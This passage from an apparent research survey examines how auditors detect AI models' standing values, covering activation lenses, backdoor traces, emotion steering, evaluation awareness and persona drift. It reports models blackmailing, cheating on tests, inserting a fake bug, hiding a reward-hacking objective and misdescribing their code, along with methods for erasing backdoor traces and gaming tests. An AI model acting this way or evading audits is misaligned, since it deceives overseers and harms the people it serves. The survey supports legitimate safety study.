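But the trace depends on how narrow the training was. When the researchers added one ordinary document for every ten on the false facts, the trace became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agent could on average name at most the general topic. This mixed training also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, but it affected the other two models much less. So a model can keep most of a planted belief while losing most of the trace. Ordinary training of a chat assistant, which covers thousands of topics, left little or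 no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may make detection methods look better than they are.

A developer or attacker can also remove the trace on purpose. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty for assigning probability to the backdoor's words when the trigger was absent. The words that would have identified the backdoor then fell far down the Activation Difference Lens's list. These models are close to the case of 50 units on 1 input in 10,000, where the average contains almost no trace.

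### Reading activations as words

An auditor who doesn't know which property to look for needs a way to read activations without choosing one first. The logit lens is the oldest simple option. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens rescales the vector from a middle layer and applies the same step to it. The highest-scoring words roughly describe what the model is processing at that layer.

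The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept in the same direction as the last layer does, which is often false. Suppose vectors have two numbers, and *U* maps the first to "spider" and the second to "table". If the later layers swap the numbers, a middle-layer vector of (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and makes the model more likely to say "spider", but the logit lens would decode it as "table".

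The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. For each layer, the researchers compute how a small change there affects the final vectors at the same and all later positions in the text, and average this over 1,000 varied prompts. The result is one matrix *J* per layer, and the lens reads

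*U J h*

where the logit lens reads *U h*, again with some rescaling. In the example, *J* swaps the two numbers, so the Jacobian lens correctly gives "spider".

The lens gives the words that an activation tends to make a model output, immediately or later, averaged over many contexts, so they may not be words the model is about to output. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, illustrates this with the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Most people think of a spider before answering "eight", and the lens is meant to find intermediate steps of this kind.

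Gurnee and colleagues also edited activations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, found "Soccer" in the lens just before it answered, and replaced that component with the one for "Rugby". The model then reported that it had thought of rugby. In a larger test, the part of a concept's representation that the lens can read made up only 6–7% of its variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The lens thus seems to find what matters for what a model can report, though the rest of the representation may still affect what the model does.

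In audits, the lens sometimes showed words that were absent from the model's text. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to find and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

### Two models trained to misbehave

The experiments that bear most directly on standing values used two model organisms. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks, first from documents that described ways of cheating and then from practice. This led to broader misbehaviour, which later safety training only partly removed. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function that checks credit-card numbers. They forced its answer to begin with "I" and read the lens at that point. Words such as "fake", "secretly"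 and "fraud" dominated the lens's output, although nothing in the request suggested deception. These words were essentially absent in a comparison model without the bad training. The cheating model showed no such signal on requests unrelated to programming.

The other model had learned to get high scores from the reward models that scored its answers in training by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate, and it hid this aim from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens output at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither word. The researchers describe this as a standing representation of the hidden objective.

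This signal is an occurrent state that recurred on every kind of prompt tested, which makes it good evidence of something standing. An auditor could find it without asking about chocolate. The cheating model's signal, by contrast, appeared only on programming requests, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed it.

The topic of the training may explain some of these results. Narrow training leaves its theme active on unrelated text, and both models had been trained on documents about the subjects that the lens detected. In the cheating model, the suspicious words were already frequent after training on the documents, before the model had practised cheating. They may therefore reflect the topic as much as any intention to deceive. The signal did grow with practice and shrink with safety training, as expected if it tracked the disposition, but the growth doesn't rule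 out that the topic contributed.

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. Its output is a list of words that doesn't show how they relate to each other, so the auditor still faces Chalmers's problem of telling an instruction to kill humans from an instruction not to. Some computations also bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a misbehaviour practised often enough to become automatic might do the same.

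Intervening on activations can help an auditor find out why a model behaved well in a test. In one blackmail test, an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, although it still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

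### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed study of how an occurrent state affects misbehaviour, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed patterns that were also common in neutral text, leaving one direction for each emotion. Researchers find directions for personas in much the same way.

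The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" direction was more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, though the two prompts differed by a single digit.

They also affect what the model prefers. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and computed an Elo score for each activity. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, an increase of that size would make it choose the steered one about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

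Steering had large effects on misbehaviour. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted blackmail in one version of the email test, with a steering strength of 5% of the typical size of the activations.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The researchers used an early version of the model for this, because the final one recognised the test too often ever to blackmail anyone.

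The model also attempted seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it. In one steered run where the model cheated, its written reasoning was composed and methodical, with no visible sign of desperation, so a monitor that reads only text would have had little evidence to work with.

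These interventions are better evidence of a causal role than any probe's accuracy, especially since steering away from "desperate" reduced the misbehaviour. Some evidence also suggests that the direction matters without steering. Across six versions of the blackmail test, those in which "desperate" was naturally more active tended to produce more blackmail, though six is a small sample.

The effect of steering did not depend simply on whether the mood was good or bad. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, while steering away from "nervous" increased it. Strong steering toward "angry" made blackmail less common partly because the model told the whole company about the affair instead, so an auditor who counted only blackmail would have recorded an improvement.

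### Whether the emotions last

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions track the emotion that matters for the present stretch of text and the words about to follow. They found no sign that the directions track a lasting state, such as the desperation a person usually continues to feel for a while even when talking about something else. While the model reads a user's message, the directions mostly reflect the user's emotion, and just before it replies they shift to the emotion of the coming reply. The activations at that point predicted the emotion of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The model uses the same directions for whoever is speaking, whether that is the user, the assistant or a character in a story.

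The researchers then searched for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a character had a given emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a probe to identify the emotion from 15 options, where guessing would be right 7% of the time. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 71–83% of the time in four of the five conditions and 39% in the fifth, in which the character discussed a neutral topic.

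The probe's accuracy on held-out dialogues would look like success on its own. But when the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Probes for deception could have the same problem, since good accuracy on held-out examples shows little if those examples come from the same source as the training data.

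The model may still keep track of the assistant's emotions despite the negative result. A transformer can attend to its activations from earlier in the conversation, so it doesn't have to carry everything forward at each step. A person's mood has to persist in the brain, but a model could work out the assistant's emotion from the transcript each time. The researchers also mention that a lasting state might take a form that a linear probe cannot read.

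Other authors doubt that "emotion" is the right word. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the directions change the model's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. An auditor who wants to predict blackmail doesn't need to settle that question, but shouldn't assume that a model with an active "desperate" direction will behave like a desperate person in other ways.

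A more technical objection is that the directions could identify emotions in text by representing only which words go with which emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats part of the analysis with word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers for individual words that take no account of context. Averages of these vectors were also enough to identify emotions, even in texts that never named them, because a story about desperation contains words like "arrest" and "jobless". The objection is strong against the probing results but much weaker against steering, since word associations wouldn't explain why adding the "desperate" direction makes a model cheat. Zare accepts that steering shows the model uses these representations, but calls this a weak form of use, because nobody has shown that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion would.

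One result in the study concerns a standing property. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same directions to compare the model before and after assistant training, on both neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. Training had made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before the reply, and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less active. The pattern of changes was nearly the same for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. The emotions come and go with the text, but training had changed which ones tend to arise, and averaging over prompts was enough to reveal this. The same average could easily miss a surge of desperation that occurs only when the text indicates that the model is about to be shut down.

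## Tests of values and behaviour across contexts

Averaging a model's answers can hide rare misbehaviour, so an auditor who can observe only behaviour has to vary the situation deliberately and record which situation each answer came from.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model values honesty. Rewording a question without changing its meaning shows whether the model's honesty depends on phrasing. Raising the stakes shows whether the model stays honest when a lie would help it finish its task. The auditor can also change the role (tutor or salesperson), the task (answering a question or filing a report with real tools) and the signs that the exchange is a test. If the model stays honest through all these changes, honesty is a good candidate for a standing value. If its honesty disappears in some situations, those situations help define the disposition, as in Schwitzgebel's example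 of a computer that is stable except after a print job.

A model's answers should promote the same kind of outcome across contexts, even when the answers differ. For example, a model that cares about users' health should recommend rest to one person and a hospital to another. Consistency of this kind is harder to measure than whether the answers stay the same.

### Character traits as patterns of behaviour

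Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a character trait without referring to anything inside the model. The auditor draws contexts from some distribution of inputs and records the model's response to each. A *measure* *m* takes a list of these context–response pairs and returns a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. A trait is a particular score *s*, and a model shows that trait consistently to the extent that

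E[(*m* − *s*)²]

is small, where E is the average over many lists from the same distribution. A character is a set of such scores, one for each measure.

The definition suits a dispositionalist, but the result depends on how the auditor groups the answers. Suppose one model tells the truth 90% of the time in every kind of situation, and another always tells the truth in nine kinds and never in a tenth. If each list mixes the ten kinds at random, both models average 90% with the same spread, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. If the auditor scores each kind separately, the first model gets about 90% on all ten, while the second gets 100% on nine and 0% on the last.

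A model can also look more consistent just because the auditor asked more questions. With a random mix, the typical deviation for either model is about 9.5 percentage points for lists of 10 answers and 3 points for lists of 100.

Ward and colleagues also offer a test of whether a model intends an outcome. The auditor changes the context so that the outcome will happen anyway, then checks whether the response changes. For example, a model might tell a user who reports a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it recommends aspirin instead when the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, this is evidence that the first reply was intended to get an ambulance there. On multiple-choice questions of this kind, the largest models got close to a perfect score for helpful intentions.

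No model consistently intended unethical means to a goal, but two Llama models typically chose the unethical option whether or not it served the goal. Because their choice didn't depend on the goal, they didn't intend the outcome under this definition. An auditor would still not want to pass them.

The same framework describes how traits develop during a conversation. Let *sᵢ* be the score over the *i*th stretch of it. A trait is *stationary* if *sᵢ* and *sᵢ*₊₁ have the same distribution, so that earlier behaviour makes no difference to later behaviour. It is *reflective* if the expected score in a new stretch equals the score in an earlier one:

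E(*s* | conversation so far) = *sᵢ*.

To tell these apart, the researchers started conversations with answers they had chosen, then scored the answers that the model added. GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary, while an older model, davinci, mirrored the harmfulness of the planted answers. After ten mostly untruthful answers, GPT-4's average truthfulness hardly changed, but its scores became much less consistent. After longer runs of untruthful answers, GPT-4 began to mirror them, while the weaker models did not. The researchers suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

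These models are now old, but the results are a reason not to rely on averages and short conversations. They also show that a more capable model can be less stable than a weaker one.

### Stated and acted preferences

Psychologists often measure traits by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned such questionnaires into situational judgment tests, which are short, realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, one that fits the original statement and one that goes against it.

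The researchers started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that made no sense for an adviser, such as sweating when anxious, and used a language model to write 16 dilemmas for each of the remaining 161. Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,357 of about 2,500 remained. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the better action. Finally, 25 language models answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words, and another model classified the answers.

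In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters would have waited, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Leading models generally agreed with unanimous raters, but when 80–90% of raters agreed, the models sided with the minority in roughly 15–20% of cases.

When the raters were divided, the models still tended to give the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is fair if a model is supposed to represent the range of human opinion. For an audit, the result is better read as evidence that models have stable positions on particular dilemmas, since a person who answered the same question 20 times would probably repeat themselves too.

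The researchers then asked the models to rate their agreement with the original statements. They compared these ratings with the models' choices in the dilemmas, excluding those where at least 70% of raters agreed, because a model might give an obviously correct answer whatever its disposition. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A model's rating also often failed to predict whether the model would show more or less of a trait than other models.

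The failure to predict rankings is the stronger evidence that questionnaires are a poor guide to how models will advise people. The midpoint of a seven-point scale needn't correspond to half of the dilemmas, and the researchers had deliberately picked dilemmas on which people were split, but neither problem affects comparisons between models. The comparisons are less informative about how a model would act on its own behalf, since a model that advises caution might still take risks itself, and vice versa.

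### Conflicts between values

Asking about one value at a time shows little about priorities, because most models will endorse both fairness and efficiency. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries in which two values conflict, using a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. In one query, a user asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured this, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

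Twelve models from four developers answered the queries, and AI judges scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 queries. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

Models from the same developer shared some priorities. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, for example, and OpenAI's models on efficiency. Social equity and business effectiveness showed no clear pattern by developer, though individual models varied a lot. A priority that shows up across thousands of unrelated queries is a plausible standing value.

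The researchers also compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's model specification, its public document on how its models should behave. On the queries that divided models most, all five violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as usual. Many of these queries exposed contradictions in the specification, such as between assuming that users mean well and refusing dangerous requests. The models' choices in such cases seemed arbitrary. An auditor may find that a model has no standing value on these points and only reacts to the details of each prompt.

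The scores depend on judgment. Three AI judges agreed only moderately about whether answers followed the specification (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude models also did most of the scoring for values, using a list drawn from Claude's conversations, which may have distorted comparisons between developers.

### From answers to actions

In all these tests, the model responds with text. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's questionnaire answers are unlikely to show how it will behave as an agent, meaning a system that uses tools and acts over many steps. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's inputs and carries out its commands. To infer an agent's safety from a questionnaire, an auditor must assume that the model's answers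 generalise to its behaviour in a scaffold, and that this behaviour generalises across real situations. They argue mainly against the first assumption.

One of its examples shows how much a questionnaire can differ from the situation an agent would face. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent inside the company would instead come across the replacement in one email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip. It would have to think of copying itself without anyone mentioning it, then do so in many small steps, each of which might look harmless. Its memory and its prompts to plan ahead would also change how it processed the situation.

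Sensitivity to wording adds to the problem, because if a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be an incorrect prediction of what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out when acting as agents.

They accept that the evidence is preliminary and that the question is empirical. Their argument shows that a good questionnaire score is weak evidence of safety until someone has checked it against the model's actions, not that the answers are uninformative. Tests of agents have a milder version of the same problem, since customers can put a model into scaffolds that its developer never tried.

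### Models' descriptions of their own behaviour

Self-reports were more accurate in experiments where researchers had trained a model to have a particular tendency. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions such as whether to take $50 or a 50% chance of $100. The training answer was always the riskier option, and the data contained no mention of risk. When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" in 97% of cases. A version trained on the safer options always answered "cautious".

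Another set of models learned to steer users into saying a secret word, such as "bark", without saying it themselves. Although the word never appeared in the training dialogues, the models picked it out of a list of 100 with more than 90% accuracy.

These reports weren't entirely about the models themselves, because the risk-seeking model also tended to describe a user's friend Lucy as risk-seeking, though less strongly. Adding training examples in which other people had ordinary attitudes removed most of this effect.

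The contrast with the questionnaire results may come from the training. These models had learned one extreme policy from uniform examples, whereas an ordinary model's impulsiveness varies from case to case and is harder to summarise in a number. None of these studies tested this explanation.

Betley and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor, in which the secret word depended on the first digits of a made-up code in the user's message. When asked whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message, these models gave "yes" a probability of 0.95. Models trained on the same data with the codes shuffled gave it 0.75. An auditor with one suspect model and no comparison model could easily misread either figure.

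The models also couldn't name the trigger. The researchers link this to the "reversal curse", the tendency of models that have learned "A is B" to fail at "B is A". Self-description is roughly the opposite of Khilar's method, which finds a trigger word in the weights but not what the word does. Both could be useful in the same audit, but a model that had learned to deceive might also lie about itself.

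### Misbehaviour confined to some contexts

Some of the same researchers also found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In one version, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the model then misbehaved on other subjects only when it saw the trigger. This broader misbehaviour is closer to a hidden value than the Sleeper Agents models' habit of writing bad code.

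A model's behaviour can also depend on something as ordinary as the type of task. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had become misaligned after learning to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in how training scores their work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that standard training on human ratings made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to make this distinction. It probably arose because the safety training corrected the model's behaviour in one kind of setting and left it largely unchanged elsewhere.

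Anthropic found a similar gap in its own products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. These models sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as agents in fictional companies. The researchers considered whether later training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that safety training had mostly failed to cover these situations, so the models relied on what they had learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

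Auditors can also look for failures other than blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four in leading models that act as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Training that carries over to new situations

If training changes a standing value, behaviour should improve in situations that look nothing like the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training Claude Sonnet 4 further. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, in which the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

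| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid misbehaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

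In the training shown in the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations close to the tests. The model also did better on a separate, broader automated assessment, whereas training on dilemmas similar to the tests had not reduced misbehaviour on measures outside them.

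The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered. To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, close to its original level.

Documents about the constitution, together with stories in which AI systems behave well, also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, adding descriptions of tools to chat-based safety training made the model's behaviour as an agent improve faster, even though it never needed the tools. These effects are hard to explain as memorised answers to particular tests.

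The change seems to have been incomplete. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who asks only about Claude's values may therefore get a better answer than the model would give about itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling these tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the tests, but it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its clean record in the 180 blackmail runs described earlier is therefore weaker evidence of good values than the same record would be for a model without such training. Auditors need to know which tests resemble the training data, and usually only the developer can tell them.

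Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a more direct reason for caution in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two models on documents about different specifications, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning, and the models generalised to different values. Good behaviour on the fine-tuning examples therefore did not show which values a model had learned, which is a practical case of the ambiguity in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

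Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim to have ruled out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Some of the improvement might come from the models recognising the tests, particularly where the training examples were close copies of them.

### How often models recognise tests

Models can often recognise a test when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which came from tests. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. The real-use transcripts came from public sources and may differ from a developer's actual traffic. The benchmark also measures only whether models can tell the difference when prompted, not whether they consider it unprompted or act on it.

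*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

An audit could understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the exchanges it treats as tests and 20% of the others. If it recognises 80% of tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. If it also mistakes a tenth of real exchanges for tests, its rate in use will be 18.1%, nearly four times as high.

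Real models sometimes behave worse in tests, however. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the evaluation's purpose.

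The researchers then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about what a test is for may therefore matter more than whether it notices the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise argues that the effect on a model's behaviour depends on how its reasoning frames the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns against safety claims that don't specify which kind of awareness they measure.

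In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) began a task that tempts models to cheat with a single line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite the apparent conflict, because the line also hints at the objective by mentioning behaviour and not just testing. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

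In some runs of the same experiments, Fable 5.2 described its solution as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which concealed what the code did. These runs looked honest at first, and peralice suspected that the grader had flagged them by mistake. An auditor who scored only the model's account would have counted them as good behaviour.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. To find out, an auditor would have to run the same scenarios with the signs of testing strengthened, weakened and removed, and compare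 the model's behaviour.

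## Persona shifts caused by prompts and long conversations

Signs of a test can change how a model behaves, and so can other features of a prompt. A prompt that changes the model's persona can even reverse its apparent values.

### One set of weights, many characters

In the main phase of training, a model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, real and fictional. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to track what each one wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. Later training makes the helpful assistant the default character.

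A simplified formula shows how a prompt can then change what a model seems to value. Suppose the model's answer depends on which character *c* is speaking. The probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*),

where the sum runs over all the characters. Suppose the assistant helps with a certain harmful request 1% of the time and a villain helps 90% of the time. If an ordinary prompt gives the villain a probability of 1%, the model helps in about 1.9% of cases. If a role-playing prompt raises that probability to 80%, the model helps in about 72%. The weights are the same in both cases, and so are the two characters.

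*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind inside a model. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from its choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict this from its activations. They compared the probe's scores for 500 harmful tasks with its scores for harmless tasks on the same topics. For the default assistant, the scores were on average 4.52 points higher for the harmless tasks. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, they were 1.15 points higher for the harmful tasks.

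The wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the reversal, because a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text still scored the harmless tasks higher. The probe's direction also affects what Gemma does. Adding it to the words describing one task and subtracting it from those describing the other could move the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

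### The Assistant Axis

Real models probably don't keep a list of separate characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the structure that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B have instead.

1. Draw up a list of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each.
2. Ask the model the same 240 questions under each system prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gives 1,200 responses per role. Collect another 1,200 from the model as its default assistant.
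3. Have another language model judge whether each response adopts the role fully, partly or not at all, and discard those that don't adopt it.
4. Average the middle-layer activations over the remaining responses to get a role vector. Full and partial role-playing get separate vectors, so each model ends up with between 377 and 463.
5. Find the main ways in which the role vectors differ.

Finally, the researchers used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Activations have thousands of dimensions, but between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variation among roles.

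The first component was very similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role on this component, but it was nearer the middle on the other leading components.

This led the researchers to define the Assistant Axis as

*a* = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors),

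which is the same recipe as for a simple probe. A response's position on the axis is the component of its average activation along *a*. If the default assistant averages (5, 2) and the roles average (1, 2), *a* is (4, 0). After rescaling *a* to length 1, a response with activation (2, 7) has position 2, which is closer to the average role than to the assistant.

The axis seems to exist before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer two models that had not yet had this training, the models more often continued "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose.

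### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can move along this axis without being asked to play a role. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with a leading AI model playing the user and no system prompt for the model under study. The models stayed close to their default in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three models studied and all three AI systems that played the user.

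Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near its default persona. It moved away when users described painful experiences, demanded to know what being an AI feels like, or asked for writing in a particular voice. The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a response's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. Drift therefore seems to be mostly a state that each new message produces, although what a user writes also depends on the conversation so far.

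An auditor who asked only short technical questions would see the model near its default persona and might learn little about how it treats a distressed user. In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually came to encourage a user's suicidal thoughts.

A model's distance from its default persona roughly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. The researchers began conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the default, the more often the model later gave a harmful answer (a correlation of 0.39–0.52). But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default, and the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. A monitor that used only this distance would wrongly flag many harmless characters.

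### Steering and activation capping

The researchers tested whether position on the axis affects behaviour using persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something harmful by assigning it a character who would. The jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Steering toward the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much less common, and the models usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. Steering away made the models more likely to adopt an assigned role fully. When Qwen was told that it was an economist, its answers normally still named Alibaba as its developer, but after steering they gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

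Constant steering also changes responses that were fine already. Activation capping intervenes only when the position falls below a threshold *τ*. With *a* rescaled to length 1, it replaces each activation *h* with

*h* − *a* · min(*h*·*a* − *τ*, 0).

In the earlier example, *a* becomes (1, 0). If *τ* is 4, the activation (2, 7) becomes (4, 7), while (4.5, 7) doesn't change. The researchers set the threshold near the default assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

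Capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. The chosen settings also worked in their case studies, where the capped Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress and suggested talking to other people. But the axis may miss part of the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues think some of it is probably encoded in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

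Capping also complicates an audit of the weights. A developer could run the same weights with capping in one product and without it in another, and the two products would have different dispositions.

### Prompts and fine-tuning on one scale

The Assistant Axis measures one broad property. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure single traits such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to make things up. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which uses the same recipe, describes writing one system prompt that encourages a trait and one that discourages it, then computing

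*v* = (average activation with the trait encouraged) − (average with it discouraged).

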